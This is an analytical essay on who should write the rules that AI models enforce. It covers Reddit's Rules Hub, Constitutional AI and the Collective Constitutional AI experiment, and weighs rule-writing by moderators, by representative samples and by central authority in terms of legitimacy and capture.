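# Who writes the community rules that AI models enforce: legitimacy and capture by active minorities

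## How a community's written rules come to be enforced by a model

Many online platforms have two levels of rules. The platform's own rules bind everyone who uses it, and particular communities on it, such as a forum for beekeepers or the Croatian edition of Wikipedia, have further rules that volunteers usually write. For years the same volunteers also did most of the enforcing, by reading posts and deleting the ones that broke a rule. Platforms have now begun to pass some of that work to large language models, which can apply rules written in ordinary prose. AI developers do something related when they train a chatbot on a written list of principles, and a few have asked members of the public to help write the list. In both cases, a model applies a text to a great many people who had no part in writing it. This raises the old political question of who is entitled to write the text, and the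 more practical question of how easily a small, determined group can take over the writing.

Reddit, one example of this arrangement, has more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, and over 130 million daily visitors, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules and remove content that breaks them. In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, a tool that lets moderators delegate some of this removal to a language model.

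### Rules Hub, step by step

Suppose the moderators of a gardening forum write the rule "Criticise the plant, not the planter" to keep people civil. In Rules Hub, they decide whether the software should enforce the rule or leave it on the page for human moderators to apply. If the software enforces it, they then choose what happens to a post that breaks it. The mildest option sends the post to the moderation queue, a list of items for moderators to review. Filtering is stricter, since a filtered post on Reddit has long meant one that is hidden until a moderator approves it. The strictest option removes the post with no human involved.

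Moderators can test the rule on older posts before switching it on, according to Horne (2026) in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*. The gardeners could check whether it would have removed last month's thread of friendly insults about a member's dying ficus and, if so, reword it and test again. Once the rule is live, the model compares each new post or comment with what Reddit calls the rule's "intent". A log records why the rule triggered, and moderators can use it to adjust the wording. Reddit's summary of the process, quoted by Social Media Today, describes each of these steps as something moderators do and does not mention ordinary members.

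Reddit has been cautious about where it turns the tool on. Moderators from more than 700 communities tried it in the months before the announcement. It then went to new communities, meaning subreddits created on or after July 5, 2026, according to the company changelogs reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). Horne reports that in August the company conceded it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. On September 9 Reddit extended access to communities that had never configured the older tool, Automod, and to moderators who had recently signed up for early access. The October changelog has nothing further on Rules Hub, and as of early November the wider release planned for later in 2026 had not appeared in these notes.

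That order of rollout probably affects who writes the rules. A subreddit that is a few weeks old, or that never set up Automod, is likely to be small, and its members have had little occasion to argue about the rules. So one founder, or a founder and a couple of friends, will often have written the first community-level rules that Reddit's model enforces.

Reddit also wrote in its September changelog that improvements to the model would let Rules Hub cover rules it had not been able to support, and that some rules "previously turned off may now be enabled", with a warning to the affected communities beforehand. Moderators write the rules, but whether a rule can be enforced automatically depends on what the company's model can handle at the time.

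### What Automod did differently

AutoModerator (Automod) has done most of the automatic enforcement on Reddit for over a decade. A moderator gives it conditions, typically lists of keywords or regular expressions (formulas for patterns of characters), and an action to take when a post matches. Automod only checks for matches, so to enforce the gardeners' civility rule, somebody has to guess which words rude people use. A list containing "idiot" will catch the member who writes "I'm an idiot, I drowned my cactus" and miss the one who writes "people like you shouldn't be allowed near a watering can."

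Moderators put up with this because otherwise they would have had to read everything. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reported that the tool saved time and perhaps spared moderators some psychological strain, but that people still had to fix its mistakes. The configurations also become outdated. Horne remarks that the rules in force may have been written by someone who has since left the subreddit.

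Rules Hub is to take over only this enforcing part of Automod, and The Next Web reports that Reddit will leave existing set-ups alone until it has tested the replacements with moderators. Two other systems will share the work: a set of safety filters, and Post and Comment Guidance, which acts while the user is still writing. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a version of Post and Comment Guidance that checks links against the community's existing rules and warns the user before the post goes live.

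Replacing patterns with prose improves accuracy, and it also changes who can see and write the rules that are enforced. A subreddit that relies on Automod has a rule that members can see and a configuration that few people apart from its author understand, and the two can diverge for years without anybody noticing. In Rules Hub, as Reddit describes it, the model works from the rule itself, so members can see more of what governs them. Any moderator with a grasp of English can also write an enforceable rule, a job that used to fall to the one moderator who knew regular expressions. But whoever controls the wording of a rule now controls its enforcement, with no technician in between, so there is more to gain from controlling the wording.

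### Two routes from text to behaviour

Rules Hub puts the rule and the post together in the model's input, and the model returns a verdict. This is the quicker of the two ways written rules can shape what a model does, because the model itself does not change. If the moderators reword a rule, the new wording applies to the next post.

Several developers now offer models built to apply written rules. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, in two sizes of roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, with weights that anyone can download. The user supplies a written policy and a piece of content. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and then classifies the content, so a moderator who disagrees can look for the step that went wrong. OpenAI trained the model to apply whatever policy it receives, rather than one fixed list of forbidden content. A games forum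 could use it to identify posts about cheating, and a shopping site could give the same model a policy on fake reviews. OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better on difficult categories, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

Language models were unreliable at enforcing a community's written rules not long ago. *LLM-Mod* (2024) tested one on 744 posts from nine subreddits. The model correctly passed 92.3% of the posts that broke no rule but did poorly at catching the posts that did. Models have improved a great deal since then.

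The slower route is through training. A developer writes a constitution, a list of principles for the model's general conduct, and uses it to alter the model. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the method. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle from the list, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer trains a separate scoring model on those picks, then uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to push the original model towards answers that score well. Through this training, the principles shape the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so the developer no longer needs to give it the list. Members of the public can help write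 a constitution, as they did for a model Anthropic trained in a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI.

A bad community rule affects one forum, and a moderator can delete it the same day. If a bad principle is in the model's constitution instead, it affects everyone who uses the model and lasts at least until the developer retrains it, and users can seldom point to its effect in any single answer.

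The routes also meet, because somebody has already trained the model that enforces a subreddit's rule, and that training affects how it applies the rule. A verdict depends on the rule, the post and the model's weights, and the moderators control only the rule. If the gardeners forbid "disrespect", the model will apply the rule to whatever it has learned to count as disrespect.

### Who delegates what to whom

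A subreddit's moderators work under other authorities that can overrule them, the highest of which is the law. Since June 24, 2026, Reddit has required EU users it judges to be under 18 to verify their age before they see mature content, to comply with the European Union's Digital Services Act. No subreddit can exempt itself. But the law lets companies decide most questions of what people may say to each other online. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most liability for what their users post and for removing posts in good faith.

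Reddit's sitewide policies apply to every community, and paid staff enforce them with automated tools. Reddit calls these employees "admins", although Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers. In a July 2026 post reproduced by Releasebot, Reddit said it acts on hateful or violent content, on average, less than five seconds after detecting it. Its systems will therefore usually have acted on such content before any moderator sees it.

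Reddit also controls the tools that moderators use. It is closing the public interface through which volunteers have run home-made bots, and those bots must move to the company's Developer Platform. The last access is due to end in March 2027. A team that distrusts Rules Hub may still be able to automate its work another way, but on Reddit's terms. If a platform buys its model from an AI developer, that developer also influences enforcement through its terms of use and the training it has given the model.

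Delegated authorship begins at the level below the platform, the community, where the company lets other people write rules that its model will apply. *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing* (2023), a set of interviews with fifteen Reddit moderators, describes subreddits as making rules that "supplement site-wide policy". Subreddits have wide freedom to add restrictions, but they cannot permit anything Reddit forbids.

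The power delegated to a "community" goes to its moderators. On Reddit, whoever creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator and chooses the others, and nothing obliges them to hold an election. In an interview for *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year* (Pringle, 2026), Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, said moderators would probably refuse to become paid employees. Wong imagined them answering, "This is our community, we set the rules", where "we" means the moderators. Wong has an interest in the point, since Reddit gets their labour free, but the description of how moderators see themselves is believable. The work also seems to favour people with time to spare, as Pringle found recruitment posts asking for about three hours a day.

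Individual users can vote posts up or down, report them, or go elsewhere. In a report filed under Californian law for the last quarter of 2023, Reddit called its system "akin to a democracy", saying that everyone can vote and organise. But these votes only affect how visible posts are, and do not choose moderators or approve rules. Some users have even less say, because many subreddits turn away accounts that are too new or have too little karma, a score based on other people's votes. Reddit wants communities to rely less on these thresholds.

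### Legitimacy and capture

A rule-maker has legitimacy when people have reason to accept its rules even where they disagree with them. People often put up with rules out of habit or because leaving is a nuisance, but neither makes the rule-maker legitimate.

Political scientists divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999), separated input legitimacy, which comes from who had a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the results serve people. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between was open and accountable and followed its own procedures. Schmidt argued that good results can make up for people having little say, and that a strong say can make up for middling results. In Schmidt's account,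 a fair process cannot make up for a lack of either, but a corrupt or secretive one can discredit both.

The gardening forum can score well on one kind of legitimacy and badly on another. Three moderators wrote its civility rule in a private chat, so the rule has almost no input legitimacy. If they tested the wording on old posts, published their reasons and answered complaints, its throughput legitimacy is respectable. If the forum became a nicer place to talk, its output legitimacy is respectable too. Much of the disagreement about who should write community rules is about which kind of legitimacy people are willing to give up.

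Capture is one way to lose legitimacy, but online arguments usually define the word too loosely. In *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000), Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann studied how firms in post-communist countries dealt with the state, and drew a distinction that is also useful for community rules. They called it administrative corruption when firms paid officials to bend the way existing rules applied to them, state capture when firms paid to shape the laws and decrees themselves, and influence when firms affected the rules without paying anybody.

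Capture here means that a small group controls rule-making and uses it for its own ends, against those of the wider community. Both conditions must hold. Influence on a forum usually comes from moderator seats, free time and loyalty rather than money, but there is still a difference between bending a rule and rewriting it. A moderator who quietly deletes criticism of a friend is bending a rule that remains sound on paper, and the next moderator can apply it properly. If a group rewrites the rule so that criticism of the friend becomes a violation, the effect lasts longer, because honest enforcement now serves the group too. If the enforcer is a model that works from the text, the group only has to change the wording.

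In nearly every community, an active minority makes the rules, meaning the small share of members who take part, whatever their views. Suppose a gardening forum with 40,000 members votes on whether to ban asking strangers if a wild mushroom is safe to eat. Sixty people vote, 45 of them in favour. Nothing suggests capture, even though turnout is only 0.15%. Anyone could have voted, most of those who didn't would probably approve or not care, and a later vote could reverse the result. Now suppose that the 45 all work for one seed company, and that the rule they pass bans recommending its competitors. The turnout and margin are the same, but a bloc, meaning a group acting together to get a particular rule, has used the forum against its other members.

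To tell the two cases apart, then, one has to know whether the rule departs from what the other members want and whether they have a workable way to undo it. Turnout alone is not enough. Low turnout does make capture easier, however. A bloc of 61 accounts could outvote all 60 of the forum's regular voters, but it would need 4,001 accounts if a tenth of the membership voted.

There are three positions in the debate over who should write the rules. The first is that active members and moderators should write them, because they know the community, do the work and have to live with the result. The second is that a representative sample of the whole membership or the wider public should write them, because people who volunteer speak mainly for themselves. The third is that communities and samples may propose rules, but a developer or a public institution must make the final decision, because someone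 has to answer for what the model does and protect people whom a local majority would silence.

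## The case for rules written by active members and moderators

One argument for letting active members and moderators write the rules is that they learn about the community by doing the work. A gardening forum moderator who has read several thousand posts about dying tomatoes knows which questions come back every spring and which harmless-looking remarks come from an old feud. A moderator who writes a bad rule also has to enforce it and answer the complaints, and can reword it the same evening. Members who still dislike the rules can join another forum or start one, which is much easier than moving to another country.

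*Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026), a study of the volunteers who run a Bangladeshi Facebook group about higher education, gives a small example of such knowledge. The moderators generally banned paid promotion because they could not verify every provider. When a doubtful post arrived, they discussed the poster's intent in their private Messenger group and approved the post because it could help other members. Someone who knew only the written rule would probably have deleted it.

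Moderators can see the need for rules that look officious to outsiders, who would be unlikely to think of banning short, correct answers on a history forum. On AskHistorians, a subreddit where experts answer questions about history, moderators remove jokes, links and short answers. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) is by one of those moderators, who also studies online communities. Reddit's voting favours early comments because they have longer to collect votes. A careful answer takes time to write and may arrive after the audience has gone, so the moderators remove quick replies to make room for it. They treat AI-generated text in much the same way, since anyone can produce it faster than a historian can write, though their policy allows some uses of AI and gives members an appeal.

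The same account partly undercuts the claim that rule-writers suffer the consequences of bad rules. The AskHistorians team sometimes bans real people after mistaking them for bots, and Gilbert has watched members withdraw after being falsely accused of using AI. Those falsely accused are often people who are still learning English or people with disabilities. Moderators do suffer when a rule creates too much work, but when a rule catches innocent people, those people suffer most of the harm, and the ones who leave are no longer there to complain.

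### Ostrom's argument

The main theoretical support for this position comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, where keeping people out is costly and whatever one person takes leaves less for the rest. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), she reported that field researchers had often found users avoiding overuse without outside control, contrary to standard theory. People who made and enforced some of their own basic rules tended to look after the resource better than people under rules imposed from outside.

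Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), cites Wai Fung Lam's comparison of farmer-run and government-run irrigation canals in Nepal. After allowing for differences in the canals' surroundings, Lam found that farmers kept their canals in better repair, got more water to the fields at the far end and grew more food. A later analysis of 229 systems confirmed that farmer-run canals performed better.

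The lecture also describes an experiment in ten Colombian villages, where people who depended on local resources played a game in which they chose how much time to spend harvesting in a forest. After ten rounds, the players in five villages could talk to each other. In the other five, the experimenters announced a limit, set at the best level for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for anyone over it. Players given the limit took more from the forest than players who had only talked. A possible explanation, from Ostrom's earlier paper, is that weak outside enforcement discourages people from developing their own norms and makes cheating worth the risk.

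Readers' attention on a forum is scarce, much like water in a canal. Anyone can post, and each lazy post takes attention away from better ones, which is the problem on AskHistorians. The comparison is weaker for the users. Nepalese farmers depend on their canal and meet every year to discuss it, while members of a large forum mostly know each other as usernames. But Ostrom found in the laboratory that the gloomy prediction roughly held only when players knew nothing of each other's reputations and could not communicate, and forum members can at least communicate.

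Ostrom first looked for specific rules that led to success, but the rules differed too much from place to place. Long-lived arrangements did share more general features, which Ostrom called design principles. Five of them are relevant to who writes a forum's rules.

| Design principle | What it would mean on a gardening forum |
|---|---|
| Rules fit local conditions | Norwegian gardeners write their own rule on when to post about frost |
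| People's costs are in proportion to their benefits | Those who do the moderating get something for it |
| Most of the people affected may help make and change the rules | Ordinary members can propose and amend rules |
| Those who monitor behaviour are users or answer to users | Members can hold moderators to account |
| Government recognises the users' right to make rules | The platform leaves the forum's rules alone within broad limits |

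Ostrom reports that Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás examined more than 100 studies that had assessed the principles. Two-thirds of the studies confirmed that robust arrangements had most of these features and failed ones did not.

The principle that most of the people affected should help make the rules is awkward for moderators, because three gardeners deciding in a private chat can violate it even if their rules fit local conditions perfectly. *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* cites Pranab Bardhan's study of 48 Indian irrigation systems, which found canals in worse condition where farmers believed that a local elite had made the rules. The cause could run the other way, since farmers with a bad canal may be readier to blame an elite. Ostrom's evidence favours rule-making by local people over rule-making by distant officials. It also favours local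 arrangements in which anyone who turns up can take part, roughly as on Wikipedia, over those in which a founder and the founder's friends decide.

### What volunteers write

Reddit shows what rules volunteers write when a platform lets them. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, drew 1,000 subreddits at random from 10,000 of the more active ones. Moderators had written a total of 3,789 rules in 523 of them. The researchers read every rule and sorted them into 24 overlapping types, such as spam, spoilers and harassment, then sorted the subreddits into 28 topics. They trained classifiers on this hand-sorted set and ran them on 100,000 subreddits. The classifiers found rules in 23,752 of those, a smaller share, probably because the larger set included many quiet forums.

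Moderators cared a lot about formatting. Of the 523 subreddits with rules, 45% had one on the format of posts, 39% had one against straying off topic, and only 24% had one on harassment, possibly because Reddit's own policy already forbids it. Only about a fifth of the rules included a consequence for breaking them.

A subreddit's subject was a better guide to its types of rule than its size. The numbers of subscribers and moderators did not help to predict which types it would have, although busier subreddits were more likely to have several. Among art subreddits with rules, 85% regulated format and 56% dealt with copyright. Entertainment subreddits had rules about spoilers, and most political ones forbade "personal armies", meaning attempts to recruit members for a fight elsewhere. One subreddit required every post to contain otters. Only 3% of the hand-sorted rules appeared word for word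 in more than one subreddit.

That is roughly what one would expect if moderators used local knowledge, although some topics had so few subreddits that Fiesler and colleagues did not argue the point strongly. They studied the finished rules, not the arguments behind them, so their results cannot show whether other members wanted the rules.

Later work suggests that moderators borrow more from other forums than the wording of their rules shows. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, used archived pages to track the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023. Types of rule spread between subreddits on similar topics, and moderators who served on several forums seem to have carried some rules with them, especially rules against going off topic. So moderators often take an idea from a similar forum and write it in their own words. They are still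 drawing on experience, though some of it comes from other forums.

The archived pages partly support the claim that moderators can adjust rules quickly. On 2,691 occasions, at least half the make-up of a subreddit's rules changed between one snapshot and the next. However, a language model sorted the rules into types and agreed with the majority of human coders only 67% of the time, so some of these changes may be rewordings that the model classified differently. Subreddits also moved towards heavier regulation more often than towards lighter regulation (1,160 times compared with 796). Members may not mind at first. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) found in *Reddit Rules and Rulers* that people spoke better of a subreddit's governance after it gained a new rule, though the effect faded after about six months.

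Generative AI created a new problem for moderators, and Reddit let each community decide how to handle it. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Of the 227,737 English-language subreddits present both times, the number with a rule on AI rose from 1,348 to 2,808, or from 0.6% to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. Even in that group, about five in six had no rule on AI two years after ChatGPT appeared. Some did not need one, and in others perhaps nobody had taken the time to write one.

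The new rules about AI varied with the subject of the forum, as older rules had. Forums about art or celebrities made up nearly a third of the subreddits with AI rules, but about 6% of those with only other rules. Forums for emotional support seldom mentioned AI. Of the 4,458 AI rules that Lloyd and colleagues classified in the later collection, 55% were outright bans, 24% were bans with exceptions, and 18% were requests to disclose the use of AI. Bans are the easiest rules to write, so they may be common partly because moderators are short of time.

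Communities with similar interests can want opposite things. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes art subreddits that ban AI images and others that ration them, for example to one a week per member. On r/aianimeart every submission must be AI-generated, and on r/aiArt members may not question whether somebody used AI to make a picture. On r/RealOrAI, where members guess whether pictures are AI-generated, anyone who says one is must give reasons, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). AskHistorians moderators delete accusations of AI use. One sitewide rule on AI would spoil at least some of these forums, which is the best evidence for community-level rules. It is weaker evidence that moderators in particular should write them. Surveys and experiments can address more directly whether the rules suit members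 who took no part in writing them.

### Does staying amount to consent?

Defenders of these rules argue that members who had no say in them are free to leave. Political philosophers have disputed for centuries whether staying amounts to consent. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to a government by not emigrating. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he could jump into the sea. Staying is good evidence of consent only when people know the rules, have somewhere comparable to go, and would lose little by leaving.

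A casual reader of the gardening forum who dislikes its mushroom rule may well meet all these conditions, but a member who has answered questions there for nine years does not, because the answers and their readers would stay behind. A rival forum cannot use the same name. Perhaps half the regulars would prefer the rival, but each would move only if the others did, so they all stay and appear content. Wikipedia's licence lets dissenters copy the entire archive and start again, which is more than most communities offer, but they cannot copy the readership. Somebody with a rare disease may find that only one forum discusses it.

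Evidence on how much choice members have is indirect. Van Koevering and colleagues examined whether subreddits followed one another in adopting 19 types of rules or general styles of regulation. For seven of the 19, a subreddit was significantly less likely to follow another if the two shared many users, and it was not significantly more likely to do so for any of them. People who use several forums therefore encounter different rules. But subreddits on the same topic tended to copy each other's rules about content, though not about conduct. Someone who leaves a gardening subreddit because it bans politics may find the same ban, and possibly the same moderator, in another gardening subreddit. The study compared rules and did not track people, so it does not show how often members left because of a rule.

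Defenders can reply that the option to leave restrains moderators even when it proves nothing about members' consent. Moderators who drive away contributors end up with an empty forum, and fear of that should make them careful with everyone who remains. This is partly right, but Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively.

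A better reply is that individual consent is too high a standard for any rule-maker. Econlib's *Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules* quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's observation that anyone who lives in association with others must sometimes obey collective decisions. Even a representative sample would write rules that some members hate, and leaving a subreddit is far easier than avoiding a developer whose model much of the internet uses. This answers critics who demand everyone's agreement, but where leaving is hard, moderators still need another source of legitimacy, such as giving members a say in the rules or a way to remove the people who write them.

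### What the work earns

Many moderators would say that they should make the rules because they do the work. Gilbert calls that work "stressful, unsupported, and profoundly un-fun", and commercial platforms profit from it. It does seem unfair for people who have never moderated to overrule those who do it every night.

Yet football referees also work hard, know the game and put up with abuse, and nobody thinks this entitles them to write its laws. A defender might answer that referees are paid and work in a league somebody else built, whereas a moderator may have started the forum. The founder's claim is strong at first but weakens as other people contribute. AskHistorians would be worth little without its historians. Members also report bad posts, vote, and explain things to newcomers. Econlib describes citizens as "co-producers of rules", meaning that they help make the rules they live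 under, and this fits members as well as moderators. If work entitles people to write the rules, a great many members have some claim to do so, though nobody has measured how much each has contributed.

Ostrom's design principles separate the reward for work from the right to make rules. In the irrigation systems that *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* describes, farmers tend to receive water in proportion to the fees or labour they contribute, and most of the people affected have the right to help make the rules. Applied to a forum, these principles would give hard-working moderators a larger share of the forum's benefits, perhaps including money from the platform, but not sole control of the rules.

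Volunteer moderators' work earns them the right to refuse to enforce a rule. Nobody can order them to spend evenings enforcing one they think is stupid, so it makes sense to hear from them before a rule passes. Their right to refuse gives them a veto over some rules, which is much stronger than a right to be heard, but it does not entitle them to write rules over everyone else's objections.

The defenders' strongest reply is based on what moderators know rather than what they deserve. People who enforce a rule find out where it fails, and if somebody else writes the rules, that knowledge may never reach the text. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a community loses this expertise when its moderators stop applying the rules themselves. If they are right, the reply holds only while moderators still do a good share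 of the enforcing. A gardener who sets Rules Hub to remove rude comments automatically no longer reads each one, and after a year may know little more about rudeness on the forum than other members do. Neumann and colleagues would have models only assist human decisions, with members able to contest the results. Moderators who worked that way would still see the hard cases and keep the experience that best supports their claim to write the rules.

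## The case for rules drawn from a representative sample

If the gardening forum bans questions about wild mushrooms, the ban applies to all 40,000 members, including the 39,940 who didn't vote. They may have been content, or just busy, shy or new, and nobody can tell which. Supporters of a representative sample would consult perhaps 60 members drawn by lot, so that beginners and people with a single window box had the same chance of a seat as the regulars. The sample can be small compared with the population. A thousand people drawn at random will usually come within about three percentage points of the whole population's answer to a yes-or-no question, however large the population is. A lottery also makes it hard for an organized group to fill the seats. If 45 members work for one seed company, the chance that even one of them gets a seat among the 60 is about one in fifteen.

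### Gabriel's argument from fairness

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel made an influential case for using a fair procedure to choose principles for an AI system that people with different values can live under. He doubts that any existing moral theory is good enough to build into a model, because the leading ones either have conclusions that strike most people as wrong or leave too much undecided. Even a developer who had found the correct theory could not prove it to everybody else, because reasonable people disagree about how to live, and evidence and argument do not bring them together. The developer would be imposing its values on people who reject them, and Gabriel thinks that with a powerful technology this could end in domination.

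Gabriel considers several ways to do this. A developer could start from principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. It could ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society, a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. Or it could combine people's actual views by voting or discussion, and a representative sample could provide those views. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) adopts Gabriel's idea that a fair process gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, so people may accept the result even if they dislike some of the principles.

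An open vote also treats everyone equally in principle, since any member of the gardening forum may take part, so this argument favors a sample only if free time and confidence are arbitrary advantages too. That seems right for the mushroom rule, because having free evenings does not qualify anyone to decide about mushrooms. It is less obvious that the advantage is arbitrary for people who spend those evenings moderating.

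Gabriel also thinks that principles for AI may ultimately need support across cultures, because a society's shared principles can be oppressive and AI systems cross borders. The choice of which population to sample therefore matters, since even a perfect sample of Americans would leave out most of the people who use an American model.

### Counting votes and talking things over

Democratic theorists disagree about what people in a representative sample should do once they have been chosen. Social choice theorists study how to combine the preferences people already have, while deliberative theorists think people should first hear each other's reasons, as they do in a citizens' assembly.

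Suppose 35 of the 60 gardeners favour the mushroom ban. Someone who only counts votes would pass it, but a deliberative theorist would first have all 60 hear from a moderator who remembers a poisoning scare and a member who identifies fungi for a living. After discussing it, they might prefer a rule that no one had proposed and that a vote therefore could not have chosen, such as allowing the question but forbidding anyone to answer that a mushroom is safe.

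After a weekend of expert talks, though, the 60 know more about mushrooms than the other 39,940 members and may no longer agree with them. Their rule shows what members might want if they had all spent a weekend on the question. Some members will accept that as a reason to follow it, and others will feel that 60 strangers have overridden the views they actually hold.

### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

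In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into technology, asked about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They trained a model on the resulting principles. Huang and colleagues believe it was the first language model trained on principles from a public process.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post from October 2023, describes how the organisers chose whom to consult. They considered recruiting through social media advertisements, their own contacts, and networks such as Black in AI before settling on a sample of US adults matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography. A survey company recruited 1,002 people but could not match them by race with the tools it had.

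The organisers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In a pilot without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic text. Huang and colleagues expected the filter to cause little bias because a March 2023 survey had found that 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT. But 42% did not, and many people who have heard of something never discuss it. The sample therefore resembled American adults in age and income but left out those who paid least attention to AI, whom an open vote would probably have missed too.

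Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source site where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They made people vote 30 times before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers report an average of 34 votes per person, although dividing the total by 1,002 participants gives about 38.

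The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, cutting them to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and anything it judged irrelevant or technically impossible. It rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything. Today's AI agents can send emails, so that statement would now be a real question for the public. The organisers argued that their own 21 seed statements were unlikely to have made much difference among 275. But the 275 statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, so the evidence for any one principle is weaker than if all 1,002 participants had voted on it.

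Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, each made up of people who had voted alike. The organisers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement, and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 because Anthropic's constitution contained that many, and they worried that training might fail on a list of a very different length. The cut-off, in which participants had no say, came at a score of 0.723, which two groups reach if about 85% of each agree.

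The ranking excluded "AI should be an ordained minister" because few people supported it. It also excluded a statement putting the common good above individual rights and a rival statement putting individual liberty above collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. Requiring support from both groups gives some protection against one group imposing its principles on the other. But it also leaves the constitution without guidance on the questions that divided people most, so the model's answers to them depend on the rest of its training.

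The organisers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic was unsure about merging statements because keeping duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better. Its own constitution was repetitive and used the word "harmless" six times.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* has 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own constitution. One favours answers that are accessible to people with disabilities. Another favours whichever answer "has the least jealousy towards humans". A principle that the model should go along with questions "without filter" conflicts with another that forbids showing users how to harm themselves. Participants voted on statements one at a time, so nobody had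 to deal with that conflict, though a group that had to discuss the whole list would probably have noticed it. The organisers left such trade-offs to the model.

### What the public's model did

Anthropic trained two fairly small models with the same data and settings, one on the public constitution and the other on the company's own. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

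| Test | Model trained on the public constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better response. Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model, has a score of zero. Anthropic's version was slightly more harmless than the public one. Huang and colleagues label this row "Harmfulness" in their table and write that people found Anthropic's version slightly more "helpful", but they calculated the scores from how often each model won on harmlessness. The 22-point gap means that people would prefer Anthropic's version about 53% of the time, and the difference was only just statistically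 significant. The public constitution may have made the model a little less safe, but the difference is too small to settle who should write constitutions.

The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions of the BBQ test, including age, religion and disability. BBQ checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't include enough information to answer it. Anthropic called the difference in bias "clear but small".

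On questions from political surveys, both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The public's model matched every political group less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. So a representative group wrote rules that made the model's answers less like the group's own. People with strong political views can still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

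Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. They did find suggestive examples. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, which fits the public's emphasis on facts, while the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had read both constitutions and written prompts to bring out differences. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a particular principle. Anthropic also admitted that training both models on the same prompts was probably a mistake, as some of the prompts may have had nothing to do with the public's principles. The experiment shows that a public constitution can produce a working model, but it is much weaker evidence that the public controlled what the model did.

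### Public input since 2023

Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, but it did take one principle from the exercise. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the constitution for the models it announced in March 2024 includes a new instruction to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were unchanged from May 2023.

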